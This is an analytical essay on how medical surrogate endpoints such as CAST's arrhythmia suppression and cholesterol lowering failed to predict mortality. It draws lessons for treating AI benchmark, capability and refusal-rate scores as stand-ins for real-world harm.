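# Failed surrogate endpoints in medicine and what they imply for AI evaluation scores

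## Surrogate endpoints in medicine and evaluation scores in AI

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about when they judge a medical treatment. For example, a company that hopes its pill prevents strokes can show within a few months that the pill lowers blood pressure, whereas counting strokes would take years. Using blood pressure as a surrogate works only if the pill's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes. Other surrogates have sometimes failed badly. The heart-rhythm drugs in the CAST trial and the cholesterol drug torcetrapib improved the surrogates that doctors were measuring but raised the death rate.

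AI developers use test scores in much the same way. Before releasing a model (the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot), they test its abilities and behavior. There is no harm to count at that stage, so they and their regulators infer from the scores how much harm the model is likely to cause. Medical researchers have gone back many times to check their markers against deaths, while AI researchers have only begun to do the equivalent, so medicine's history is a useful guide to how such inferences can go wrong.

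### Trials, outcomes and surrogates

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison, often a placebo, and then follow both groups. Because only chance decided who received which, a difference in outcomes too large to be luck suggests that the treatment caused it. The treatment's effect is how much it changes outcomes compared with not giving it.

A phase 3 trial is meant to settle whether a drug is worth taking. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) argued that its main measure should be an event that the patient notices and wants to avoid, such as death, loss of vision or the need for a ventilator. Such events are outcomes. Under the definition they adopt, a surrogate is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that substitutes for a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions or survives".

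"Marker" is a looser term than "surrogate". It covers any measured quantity that correlates with the outcome, whether or not it is fit to replace the outcome in a trial. Cholesterol is a marker because people with high cholesterol die of heart disease more often than people with low cholesterol. This comparison between different people is not enough to make cholesterol a surrogate, because a trial has to measure what happens when a drug changes the cholesterol of a given group. Fleming and DeMets put this in a line that the field still repeats: "A correlate does not a surrogate make." The official US definition, in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), likewise reserves "validated" for a surrogate with a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific clinical benefit.

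Medical trials use surrogate endpoints mostly because the outcomes they stand in for are rare and slow to appear. Suppose that 2% of untreated patients die within a year and that a drug prevents one death in four. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial would record on average 20 deaths without the drug and 15 with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Blood pressure, however, can be measured in all 2,000 patients. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer that faced the same problem. Detecting an effect on symptomatic disease or death could have required more than 50,000 men. The investigators cut that number to about a third by counting cancers found on biopsy instead.

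There are also less obvious reasons to use surrogate endpoints. Patients in a long trial die of unrelated causes or move on to other treatments, and Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, pointed out that both can obscure differences in survival so much that an earlier endpoint gives a more precise answer. Each extra year of a trial can also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the company loses time when it has the exclusive right to sell the drug, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025).

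Surrogates are a normal part of drug testing. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that 17% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as the primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition of a surrogate. Between 2010 and 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based 45% of its new drug approvals on a surrogate. *Analysis Finds 2020 Drug Approvals Based on Smaller, Less Rigorous Trials* (Myshko, 2022) reports that nearly half of the 75 pivotal trials for the 49 novel drugs approved in 2020 used one. The FDA also has a faster route, accelerated approval, for which a surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* listed 328 such approvals by the end of 2024.

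### Blood pressure, a surrogate that has largely worked

Lowering blood pressure does not make patients feel better or walk further, as Ellenberg noted. Regulators came to accept it as a surrogate endpoint because trials had found that treatments that lowered blood pressure also reduced heart attacks and strokes. After that, a new blood-pressure drug could be approved for lowering blood pressure alone.

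Fleming and DeMets cite two of those trials. In the Hypertension Detection and Follow-up Program, patients with mild hypertension received stepped treatment, starting with diuretics (drugs that make the kidneys shed salt and water), and total mortality fell by 17%. The Systolic Hypertension in the Elderly Program, which used low-dose diuretics, confirmed the benefit for survival, stroke and non-fatal heart attack.

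Yet the same two authors thought that blood pressure, though a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics as used in that second trial, might be misleading for a new drug. A drug with a different mechanism may have other effects on the body that blood pressure readings don't measure. By 1996 two newer classes, ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers, made up nearly half of therapy, but no completed randomised trial had shown whether either class prevented cardiovascular illness or death in hypertensive patients without earlier heart disease.

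Their evidence that calcium channel blockers might do harm was thin, consisting of one case-control study and a meta-analysis of trials in patients who already had heart failure or had survived a heart attack. Blood pressure is still an accepted surrogate. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) gave it as an example of a surrogate properly validated for trials of antihypertensive drugs. But they cautioned that validation holds for a drug or a class of drugs, and may not carry over even to another drug in the same class if that drug has unintended effects of its own.

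### What AI evaluations measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, mathematical problems or software bugs to repair, with a fixed way of marking the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. It measures capability under the conditions of the test.

A dangerous-capability evaluation applies the same idea to abilities that could be used to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes these evaluations as a way to estimate whether current models have capabilities that could lead to catastrophic harm, and to predict whether future models will. Some are uplift studies, in which experimenters compare people who do a real task with an AI system to people who do it without one. Unlike a benchmark, an uplift study includes the human user, but it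 still doesn't measure the harm itself, because the experimenters choose a task that is safe to complete.

Safety evaluations test how a model behaves, for example how often it refuses requests for help with a crime, or whether testers can deliberately provoke it into misbehaving (known as red-teaming). Here "evaluation score" means the result of any of these tests, whether of capability or of safe behaviour.

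None of these scores measures harm in the world, partly for the same reasons as in medicine. The worst harms are rare, and nobody can responsibly wait for a catastrophe to calibrate a test. The harm a model does also depends heavily on who is using it, which has no close parallel in medicine. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* observes that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying a centrifuge. The same model therefore poses a very different level of risk when used by a novice than when used by a state programme that already owns the equipment.

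Healthcare offers a rare case in which researchers tested the same models alone and with users. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues that tested how well language models identify medical conditions. Given a complete, doctor-written description, the models were right 95% of the time. When people consulted them in conversation, accuracy fell to 34%, no better than for people without a model. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with queries written by patients lowered accuracy to 83%, and letting the exchange run over several turns lowered it further to 64%. Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points to what users did with the answers, which no benchmark records. The sizes of the first two drops depend on the order in which the changes are made, and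 Raman and colleagues do not expect the numbers to hold elsewhere. Even the 34% is not an outcome in the medical sense, because it counts correct identifications rather than recoveries.

### Two ways to map the comparison

Comparing a drug trial with an AI evaluation requires deciding what corresponds to the drug. "Intervention" here means whatever is being judged, which is a drug in medicine and, in AI, a change such as new training, an added safeguard or the release of a new model. The two fields can be matched in two ways, which differ in what the score replaces.

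| | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Stands in for | The probability or size of the harm a model will do | Protection: how far a measure reduces harm |
| Usual intervention | Release of a new model | Safety training or another safeguard |
| Medical counterpart | A risk marker, such as a patient's cholesterol level | A surrogate in a drug trial |
| False reassurance | The score is low, and serious harm follows | The score improves, and harm stays level or rises |
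| False alarm | The score is high, and little harm follows | The score stays poor or gets worse, and harm falls |

The capability mapping rests on a premise that *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) finds in many safety cases, which are developers' structured arguments that a system is safe. The premise is that if a model does not demonstrate a capability in testing, it probably cannot cause harm with it. When the premise is wrong, the result is false reassurance, for instance because the testers did not draw out an ability that determined users later found. Tests can also raise false alarms, as when a model answers virology questions expertly but the people who would misuse the answers have no laboratory. If would-be attackers lose as much accuracy in conversation as the users in Bean's trial did, capability scores would raise many false alarms.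 But that assumption is very uncertain, since someone set on doing harm may be more skilled and persistent than a volunteer in a health study.

Safety scores resemble drug trials more closely. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and its refusal rate on a set of test prompts rises from 80% to 98%. The training is the drug, the refusal rate is the surrogate, and the outcome is the harm people do with the model's help. If people phrase their requests in ways the test prompts did not cover, that harm may not have fallen even though the score rose. In principle, the developer could even run a randomised trial, giving only some users the safeguard, although few would defend such an experiment for grave harms.

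A capability score is more like a cholesterol reading at a check-up than an endpoint in a clinical trial. Doctors use the reading to assess a patient and predict health problems without testing a treatment. The score becomes more like a trial endpoint when evaluators ask whether a rise in the score from one model to the next brings a corresponding rise in harm.

### Who has compared AI evaluation with drug testing

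Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, compare AI evaluation with medicine at length and also draw lessons from cars and aircraft. They argue that evaluation made other industries safer because it tracked real-world risks. Drug developers test in stages before a medicine reaches the public, and doctors, patients and manufacturers report problems afterwards. Such reports revealed that COVID-19 vaccination could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Health authorities responded by issuing a warning and adjusting the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17.

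Weidinger and colleagues want early tests and later experience to inform each other in AI too. If monitoring showed that AI-written code runs correctly but that users misunderstand and misapply it, developers should also start testing whether the code is legible. This amounts to checking a surrogate against an outcome and correcting the surrogate. There was little evidence available for such checks at the time. Weidinger and colleagues report that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

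They also point out ways that AI differs from drugs. Developers build generative AI for open-ended use, the same input can produce different outputs, and some risks grow out of long relationships between a user and a system. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which reports on a workshop where participants repeatedly compared AI to drugs, adds that a drug has a stable chemical composition, while an AI system may change through updates and retraining. This is a serious difference for surrogates. Validation for one drug may not carry over to another in its class, so it is not obvious how far validation for one version of a model carries over to the next.

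Later papers have made narrower claims. *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper, argues that developers of medical AI may use benchmarks to find promising models but never to justify deploying one. Fleming and DeMets gave nearly the same advice about surrogates, which they considered useful for screening drugs in smaller phase 2 trials but rarely adequate in phase 3. Raman and colleagues propose evaluating in stages and argue that only outcome data, from a new randomised trial if necessary, can establish whether a proxy reflects a clinical result.

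*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) draws a different lesson from medicine, about sample size. The paper argues that early drug approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, and that after disasters such as thalidomide, medicine kept using trials but demanded larger ones. A clean safety test can likewise be informative. If a model responded harmfully to 1% of prompts, a test of 520 independent prompts would find no harmful responses only about 0.5% of the time. This calculation bounds the rate of harmful responses to prompts like those in the test. More prompts of the same kind would not show whether that rate predicts harm outside the test.

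The most direct use of surrogate theory is in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), by a researcher at Spotify, which treats each change to an AI product as one clinical trial. Developers commonly validate a test by showing that its scores agree with human judgement, or that it ranks models as people would. Schultzberg argues that neither result shows which changes are safe to release on the test score alone, because that requires effects on the score to predict effects on the outcome across many changes, which statisticians call trial-level association. His outcomes are commercial, such as engagement, revenue and the share of support requests resolved, so his framework would apply to harm more readily than his numbers would.

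People also use the comparison with medicine to argue for AI regulation. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, wants an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs and called for mandatory tests and a power to block release, though his preferred model is the aviation regulator (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). The critic Gary Marcus has argued since 2023 for testing AI before release and weighing its risks and benefits, as the FDA does with drugs, and he restated the argument in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, uses the example of clinical trials to argue that companies should not judge their own products.

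These proposals address who should test and who may forbid a release, but not whether the scores predict harm. An AI regulator modeled on the FDA would face the same problem, because the FDA bases many of its approvals on surrogate endpoints.

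## How a marker can improve while the outcome gets worse

A surrogate is most likely to work when the disease changes the marker, the marker causes the outcome, and the treatment acts only by changing the marker. Fleming and DeMets drew this single causal chain as the ideal, alongside diagrams of four other arrangements. In those four, the marker can correlate closely with the outcome and still be a misleading guide to a treatment's effect on that outcome.

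### Four diagrams of failure

A marker can be correlated with an outcome without being on the causal path to it. If the disease causes both, changing the marker does not change the outcome. For example, pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if they have a high count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, explain this correlation by the amount of virus in the mother's body, which affects both her CD4 count and the risk of infecting the baby. A drug that raised her CD4 count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would not protect the child.

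A disease can harm patients along several paths, while a treatment acts only on the path that runs through the marker. The marker then improves more than the patient does. Fleming and Powers describe a Swedish trial of two whooping-cough vaccines. One vaccine produced the stronger response on two leading antibody markers but cut cases by only 58%, while the other cut them by 85%. The most likely reason is that the other vaccine contained extra antigens (the components that provoke an immune response), and neither marker measured the protection these gave.

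A treatment can also help patients in ways that the marker doesn't measure, so they get better while the marker stays the same. Interferon gamma, a drug for children whose immune cells swallow bacteria but cannot kill them, was nearly rejected for this reason. The investigators first planned to keep the comparison group on placebo only long enough to measure bacterial killing, because they did not want to give sick children months of dummy injections. Before the trial began, they decided to count serious infections instead. Infections fell by 70% with no detectable change in bacterial killing, so under the original plan the investigators would have rejected an effective drug.

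In the last diagram, the treatment affects the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the disease. The heart-rhythm drugs in CAST probably killed patients this way. Fleming and DeMets considered such mechanisms the most plausible explanation for most failed surrogates, and an insidious one, because researchers often don't know they exist. They acknowledged that, even in retrospect, nobody understood the diseases and drugs well enough to be sure which diagram applied, and they marked more than one as plausible for most of their examples.

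Even in the ideal chain, a drug may produce a statistically significant change in the marker that is too small or too brief to make any difference to the patient. Conversely, if the marker is hard to measure precisely, measurement error can hide a real benefit.

### The effect as a sum

A short equation covers all of these cases:

**effect on the outcome = (slope × effect on the marker) + off-pathway effect**

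The slope is how much the outcome changes when something moves the marker by one unit. The off-pathway effect is the treatment's effect on the outcome that doesn't go through the marker. Statisticians call the part of the total effect that goes through the marker the indirect effect, and the off-pathway part the direct effect. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) explains that splitting the total this way means imagining that someone could set the marker separately from the treatment. In this simple form, the equation also assumes that the slope is the same for every patient and at every level of the marker.

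Suppose that each unit of a marker that a drug removes lowers a patient's risk of dying within five years by 0.3 percentage points. A new drug removes 8 units. Based on the marker alone, the drug should lower the risk by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points. But it also strains the heart, which adds 4 points. The net effect is −2.4 + 4 = +1.6 points. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, investigators would expect 24 fewer deaths in the drug group based on the marker, but on average they would count 16 more.

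In this invented case, the marker does cause deaths and the drug does remove it, but the prediction fails because it leaves out the second term, the drug's off-pathway harm. Any such harm above 2.4 points would have reversed the result. A drug with the same side effect would have to remove more than 13 units of the marker to offset the harm, and if a higher dose also strained the heart more, there might be no dose that did so.

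Each of the four diagrams corresponds to an error in one part of the equation:

| Diagram | Error in the equation | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| The marker is off the causal path | The true slope is zero, however strong the correlation | The marker improves and the outcome stays the same |
| The treatment acts only on the path through the marker, while other paths carry on | The slope seen among patients is too steep for this treatment | The benefit is smaller than predicted |
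| The treatment works by paths that the marker misses | The effect on the marker is near zero, and the off-pathway effect is a benefit | The marker hides a benefit |
| The treatment acts independently of the disease | Nobody has counted the off-pathway effect | The outcome can get worse while the marker improves |

The slope is too steep in the second row because untreated patients with a bad marker reading tend to be doing badly along the other paths too. When we compare patients, we attribute all of that damage to the marker, but the treatment repairs only part of it. As drawn, the last diagram is the only one in which a treatment can improve the marker and harm the patient.

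### The early cholesterol trials

Fleming and DeMets cite a meta-analysis by Gordon that pooled 50 randomised trials of ways to lower cholesterol, including diet, hormones and several kinds of drug. On average, the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10%, and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%.

A 24% rise in deaths from other causes can cancel a 9% fall in coronary deaths only if coronary deaths were more common to begin with. The three percentages are consistent if roughly 70 of every 100 deaths in the comparison groups were coronary. Treatment would then have prevented about 6 of those 70 deaths and added about 7 to the other 30.

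The 1% difference is too small to show that the treatments shortened lives overall, but the trials suggest that lowering cholesterol by these methods did not lengthen them. The average combines very different treatments, so we can't tell from it which ones caused the extra deaths. Because coronary deaths fell, it would be a mistake to conclude that cholesterol was irrelevant.

Statins later did lower total mortality. In a Scandinavian trial of patients with angina or a previous heart attack, simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Fleming said in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) that a relationship between lowering cholesterol and overall survival began to appear with these more potent drugs. In the equation, the first term had grown, and no side effect was large enough to cancel it. However,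 one statin, lovastatin, was among the treatments in the 50 trials, so the contrast is not simply between older treatments that failed and statins that worked. Fleming and DeMets also left open whether simvastatin saved lives by lowering cholesterol or in some other way, though the mortality result holds in either case because the trial counted deaths directly.

### When the outcome depends on treatment only through the marker

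The statistician Ross Prentice had already proposed a condition that would rule out off-pathway effects. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, argued that a measurement deserves the name "surrogate" only if testing a treatment's effect on it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome at all. For this to hold, the outcome must depend on the treatment only through the surrogate. With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, writes the condition as:

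**P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)**

Prentice's criterion requires that once a doctor knows a patient's marker, learning whether the patient took the drug does not change the doctor's estimate of how the patient will fare. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, but any correlated marker meets that requirement. The first requirement is harder to meet, and Prentice himself called his criterion "rather restrictive".

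It is also very hard to verify. Fleming and Powers say that a biological argument for it would require knowing the main pathways by which the disease affects patients, how far the marker captures the treatment's intended effects on those pathways, and any unintended effects the marker does not capture. They thought researchers could rarely know this much. Much of the trouble with surrogates arose because doctors did not already know all of a drug's unintended effects.

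The alternative is to check the condition against data, but this requires outcomes from patients who took the treatment, and the surrogate was supposed to make those unnecessary. Even a result that matches the prediction doesn't prove that the condition holds. Fleming gave the example of a diabetes drug that cuts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%, exactly as its effect on blood sugar would predict. The drug might still have a benefit and a harm of equal size that don't act through blood sugar. A trial measures only their combined effect, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel in the next drug.

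Randomisation does not solve the problem either. To test the condition, researchers compare treated and untreated patients who have the same marker reading, but those readings were not assigned at random. A treated patient with a reading of 32 would have had a reading of 40 without the invented drug, which removes 8 units. An untreated patient with a reading of 32 has that reading without the drug and may be healthier in other respects. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues trace this kind of confounding (a third factor that influences both marker and outcome) to measuring the surrogate after treatment has begun.

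Some statisticians think it is wrong to start by assuming that a treatment affects the outcome only through the marker. *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* discusses an earlier analysis that assumed this in a breast cancer trial. According to that analysis, predictors of death would give nearly three times as much information about the treatment's effect on mortality as the deaths themselves. The paper accepts the arithmetic but attributes the extra information to the assumption. This seems right. If a treatment can act only through the predictors, chance variation in who dies is just noise, and ignoring the deaths makes the estimate more precise. But if the treatment can kill or save people in some other way, the deaths are the only evidence of it.

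### Perfect correlation and a reversed effect

Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, showed that a marker can fail as a surrogate even when it is perfectly correlated with the outcome within each group of the trial, so a strong correlation is not enough to make a marker safe to use.

If the marker correlates perfectly with the risk of death within each group, a graph of risk against the marker has all the untreated patients on one straight line and all the treated patients on another. In the invented example, the risk in percentage points is 5 + 0.3 × marker without the drug and 9 + 0.3 × marker with it. The lines are parallel, and the drug's line is 4 points higher because the drug strains the heart.

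An untreated patient with a marker of 40 has a risk of 17%. The drug lowers the marker to 32 but raises the risk to 18.6%, because treated patients follow a different line relating marker to risk. On the untreated line, a marker of 32 means a risk of 14.6%, so anyone who knows only that line will expect an improvement. Within each group, a lower marker always goes with a lower risk, yet the drug raises every patient's risk by 1.6 points. A correlation within a group measures how tightly patients cluster around that group's line, so it gives no information about the gap between the two lines.

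Prentice's condition in effect requires the two lines to coincide. Researchers would not need the condition if they knew both lines in advance, because they could then read the treated patients' risk off the correct one. Baker and Kramer thought this would rarely be possible, partly because each new treatment probably has its own line.

In their own graph, both lines start at zero and the treated group's line is steeper, though they note that lines with different starting points give similar results. The steeper line shows how a surrogate can fail even when it lies on the only path to the disease. They use the example of adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Suppose that every bowel cancer begins as an adenoma, that 200 of 1,000 untreated people have one, and that 20 of these go on to develop cancer. A drug that prevents 50 adenomas that would never have turned cancerous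 reduces the marker by a quarter but prevents no cancers. The remaining adenomas are more dangerous on average, because 20 cancers now come from 150 adenomas instead of 200. If the drug also made some of them more likely to turn cancerous, cancers would rise while adenomas fell.

The Normal Hematocrit Trial, which compared two doses of an anaemia drug in patients with kidney failure, produced the same pattern as the parallel lines. Fleming and Powers report that patients with more red blood cells died less often in both groups, yet the dose that raised red blood cell levels more led to more deaths.

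### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this kind of reversal the "surrogate paradox" in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal criteria statisticians had proposed. Knowing the direction of the first two effects is therefore not enough to predict whether the treatment will improve or worsen the outcome.

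Statisticians define the middle step in two ways. Chen and colleagues require the surrogate to have a beneficial effect on the outcome. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, requires only that the two be positively correlated, which is usually all researchers know when they choose a marker. Under this wider definition, the paradox has three sources.

In the most straightforward case, a treatment helps patients through its effect on the marker but harms them more through a pathway that doesn't involve the marker, as with the invented drug that strains the heart.

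Confounding between the marker and the outcome can also make the outcome worse as the marker improves. Usually confounding makes a treatment useless rather than harmful, because changing a marker that has no influence on the outcome does nothing. Confounding alone leads to harm only if the marker's own effect is the opposite of what the correlation suggests. Suppose that being robust itself lowers the risk of death by 7 percentage points, and that robust people also have a marker reading 10 units higher than frail people, which raises their risk by 2 points. Their risk is 5 points lower overall, so the marker looks protective. A drug that raises everyone's marker by 10 units makes nobody more robust, so it only adds 2 points of risk.

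The paradox can also arise when the patients whose marker improves are not the ones whose survival depends on it. Suppose a drug lowers a harmful marker by 10 units in 80 of every 100 patients, but the marker doesn't affect these patients' survival. In the other 20, the drug raises the marker by 10 units, and each unit adds one point to their risk of death. Across all 100 patients, the marker falls by an average of 6 units, and each unit of reduction lowers the risk by an average of 0.2 points. Multiplying these averages predicts that the drug will lower the average risk by 1.2 points. It actually raises the average risk by 2 points, because 20 of the 100 patients each face 10 points of added risk. The prediction fails even without off-pathway effects or confounding, because multiplying the averages works only if the drug's effect on a patient's marker is uncorrelated with the marker's effect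 on that patient's risk.

Statisticians have worked out conditions under which the paradox cannot happen. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers (2026)* sets out three, crediting them to Parast and colleagues:

- Within each group, patients with a better surrogate have better chances of a good outcome.
- Treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate in the good direction, so that at any cut-off at least as many treated as untreated patients are above it.
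- At any given level of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The last condition is weaker than Prentice's, since it allows off-pathway effects as long as they are never harmful. The invented drug fails it because treated patients' risk is 4 points higher at every reading of the marker. A trial that measures only the surrogate can check whether the surrogate's distribution has shifted, and older studies may show that better readings go with better outcomes, at least among untreated patients. But surrogate data alone can't show how treated patients fare at a given reading. To find out, researchers have to follow patients on the treatment until the outcome occurs, or argue from similar treatments that this one doesn't add risk at a given reading.

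### Evaluation score and harm

With an AI system in place of a patient's marker and outcome, the equation becomes:

**effect on harm = (slope × effect on the evaluation score) + off-pathway effect**

In the earlier example, safety training raises a refusal rate from 80% to 98%. The effect on the score is 18 points, which the developer knows almost exactly. The slope is how much harm each extra point of refusals prevents. The off-pathway effect is any change in harm that the training causes other than through refusals. For example, if the training also made the model better at following instructions, its answers to the dangerous requests it didn't refuse could do more damage than before.

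A higher capability score predicts a worse outcome, since a more capable model can do more harm. A new model may also be cheaper or easier to use than the last one, and so reach more people who would misuse it, which would add to the harm even if the two models had identical scores.

Cardiologists could estimate the slope from trials that counted heart attacks and deaths among tens of thousands of patients. There is no such record for catastrophic misuse of AI, so the slope there is mostly a matter of judgement.

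An intervention can change the marker in some people and the outcome in others, and this problem may be worse for AI than for drugs. Most people whose requests a model refuses are probably curious, careless or writing fiction, and would have done no harm with an answer. The few who would do harm are also the most likely to rephrase a request until the model answers. Safety training could therefore greatly raise the refusal rate for harmless users while barely affecting dangerous ones.

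## Harm that does not pass through the marker

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the heart-rhythm drugs encainide and flecainide improved their marker about as much as doctors had hoped. Torcetrapib did the same for its marker in the ILLUMINATE trial. In both trials, the drugs also caused harm that did not pass through the marker, and this harm outweighed any benefit from the improvement.

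### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Most patients barely notice them, but they worried doctors because sudden death after a heart attack usually begins with a ventricular rhythm so fast or chaotic that the heart stops pumping. According to the NIH registry entry for the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8% to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, about half of them suddenly. Fleming and DeMets put the risk of cardiac death at almost four times as high in people with ventricular arrhythmias.

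It seemed plausible that an extra beat could set off the fatal rhythm, and that a drug that stopped the extra beats would therefore save lives. But the evidence from trials was weak. Only beta-blockers had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and they do much more than steady the rhythm. NIH lists several reasons trials of other rhythm drugs might have missed a benefit: most were small, they did not select patients with frequent extra beats, and they may have used the wrong drugs or doses. Side effects might also have cancelled out the benefit. A pilot study of 500 patients, begun in 1982, showed that a large trial was feasible, but it was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected mortality.

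The FDA had approved encainide and flecainide mainly for life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, but doctors also prescribed them widely for milder ones. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) says that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' known potential to cause arrhythmias. It cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs when the CAST results became public.

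### A trial of patients whose marker had improved

CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra ventricular beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Before randomisation, the investigators gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) and used a portable heart recorder to check whether any of them cut the extra beats by 80%, or short runs of rapid beats by 90%. Patients who responded were then randomly assigned to the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo.

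According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators' first publication of the results, 1,727 of the 2,309 patients who started this run-in had their arrhythmia suppressed and were then randomised. This design favoured the drugs, because it excluded people whose extra beats did not respond and many who reacted badly in the first weeks. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, the benefit should have appeared in these patients.

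In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data and was surprised to find that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. In the final count, summarised by Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died after an average of ten months. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

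| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Without a placebo group, doctors could easily have concluded that the drugs saved lives. A later analysis of CAST and its sequel found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than those whose beats were hard to suppress, and about a third fewer after adjustment for other differences. A doctor who gave everyone the drug and compared responders with non-responders would have seen the responders live longer, but their easily suppressed arrhythmia seems to have been a sign of a healthier heart.

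In *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991) found that about 8.5% of the 318 patients who survived the run-in but were not randomised later died or were revived after a cardiac arrest, compared with 4% of the placebo group. The patients who were not randomised had been sicker to begin with, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared them with similar patients on placebo.

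Many of the 200,000 people on the drugs had other rhythm disorders and had never had a heart attack, so the death rate in CAST can't be applied to all of them. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* cites a study that compared 236 patients who took flecainide for arrhythmias that start above the ventricles with 154 patients at a research clinic, and found no significant difference in survival over six years. The comparison was small and not randomised, but it fits the view in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* that cardiologists have applied the CAST result to many heart conditions the trial never studied. Harm that does not pass through the marker seems to depend on the patient as well as the drug.

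### How the drugs may have killed

The CAST investigators wrote in their full 1991 analysis that the mechanisms behind the extra deaths were unknown. The leading explanation since then has been that the drugs provoke fatal rhythms when part of the heart runs short of blood (ischaemia).

Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signal through heart muscle by blocking the sodium channels that carry it. Normally the signal dies out after each beat because the muscle it has just passed through cannot fire again immediately. If the signal travels slowly enough around a damaged area, the muscle at the starting point may have recovered by the time the signal returns, and the signal can keep circling. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, mention this circling, called re-entry, as one proposed mechanism of harm, with ischaemia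 and high drug levels as possible contributors. A drug could therefore suppress stray beats for months and still make a dangerous rhythm more likely when an artery narrows.

Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, tested the idea on the CAST data. For each patient they recorded whichever came first: a cardiac death or arrest, a non-fatal heart attack, or new or worsening angina (chest pain from ischaemia). The two groups had similar numbers of events, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 were fatal on the drugs, compared with 17 on placebo. They concluded that the drugs might have made otherwise survivable attacks fatal.

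This would explain why ordinary monitoring for side effects gave no warning. In the full analysis, the two groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure, angina, repeat heart attacks, non-lethal arrhythmias caused by the drugs, or the need for a pacemaker or heart surgery. If the drugs made the same attacks deadlier, non-lethal complications would have had no reason to increase. The deaths did not look unusual either, because patients like these sometimes die suddenly without any drug. A doctor treating 20 such patients with the drugs would have seen about one extra death in ten months, with nothing to connect it to the prescription.

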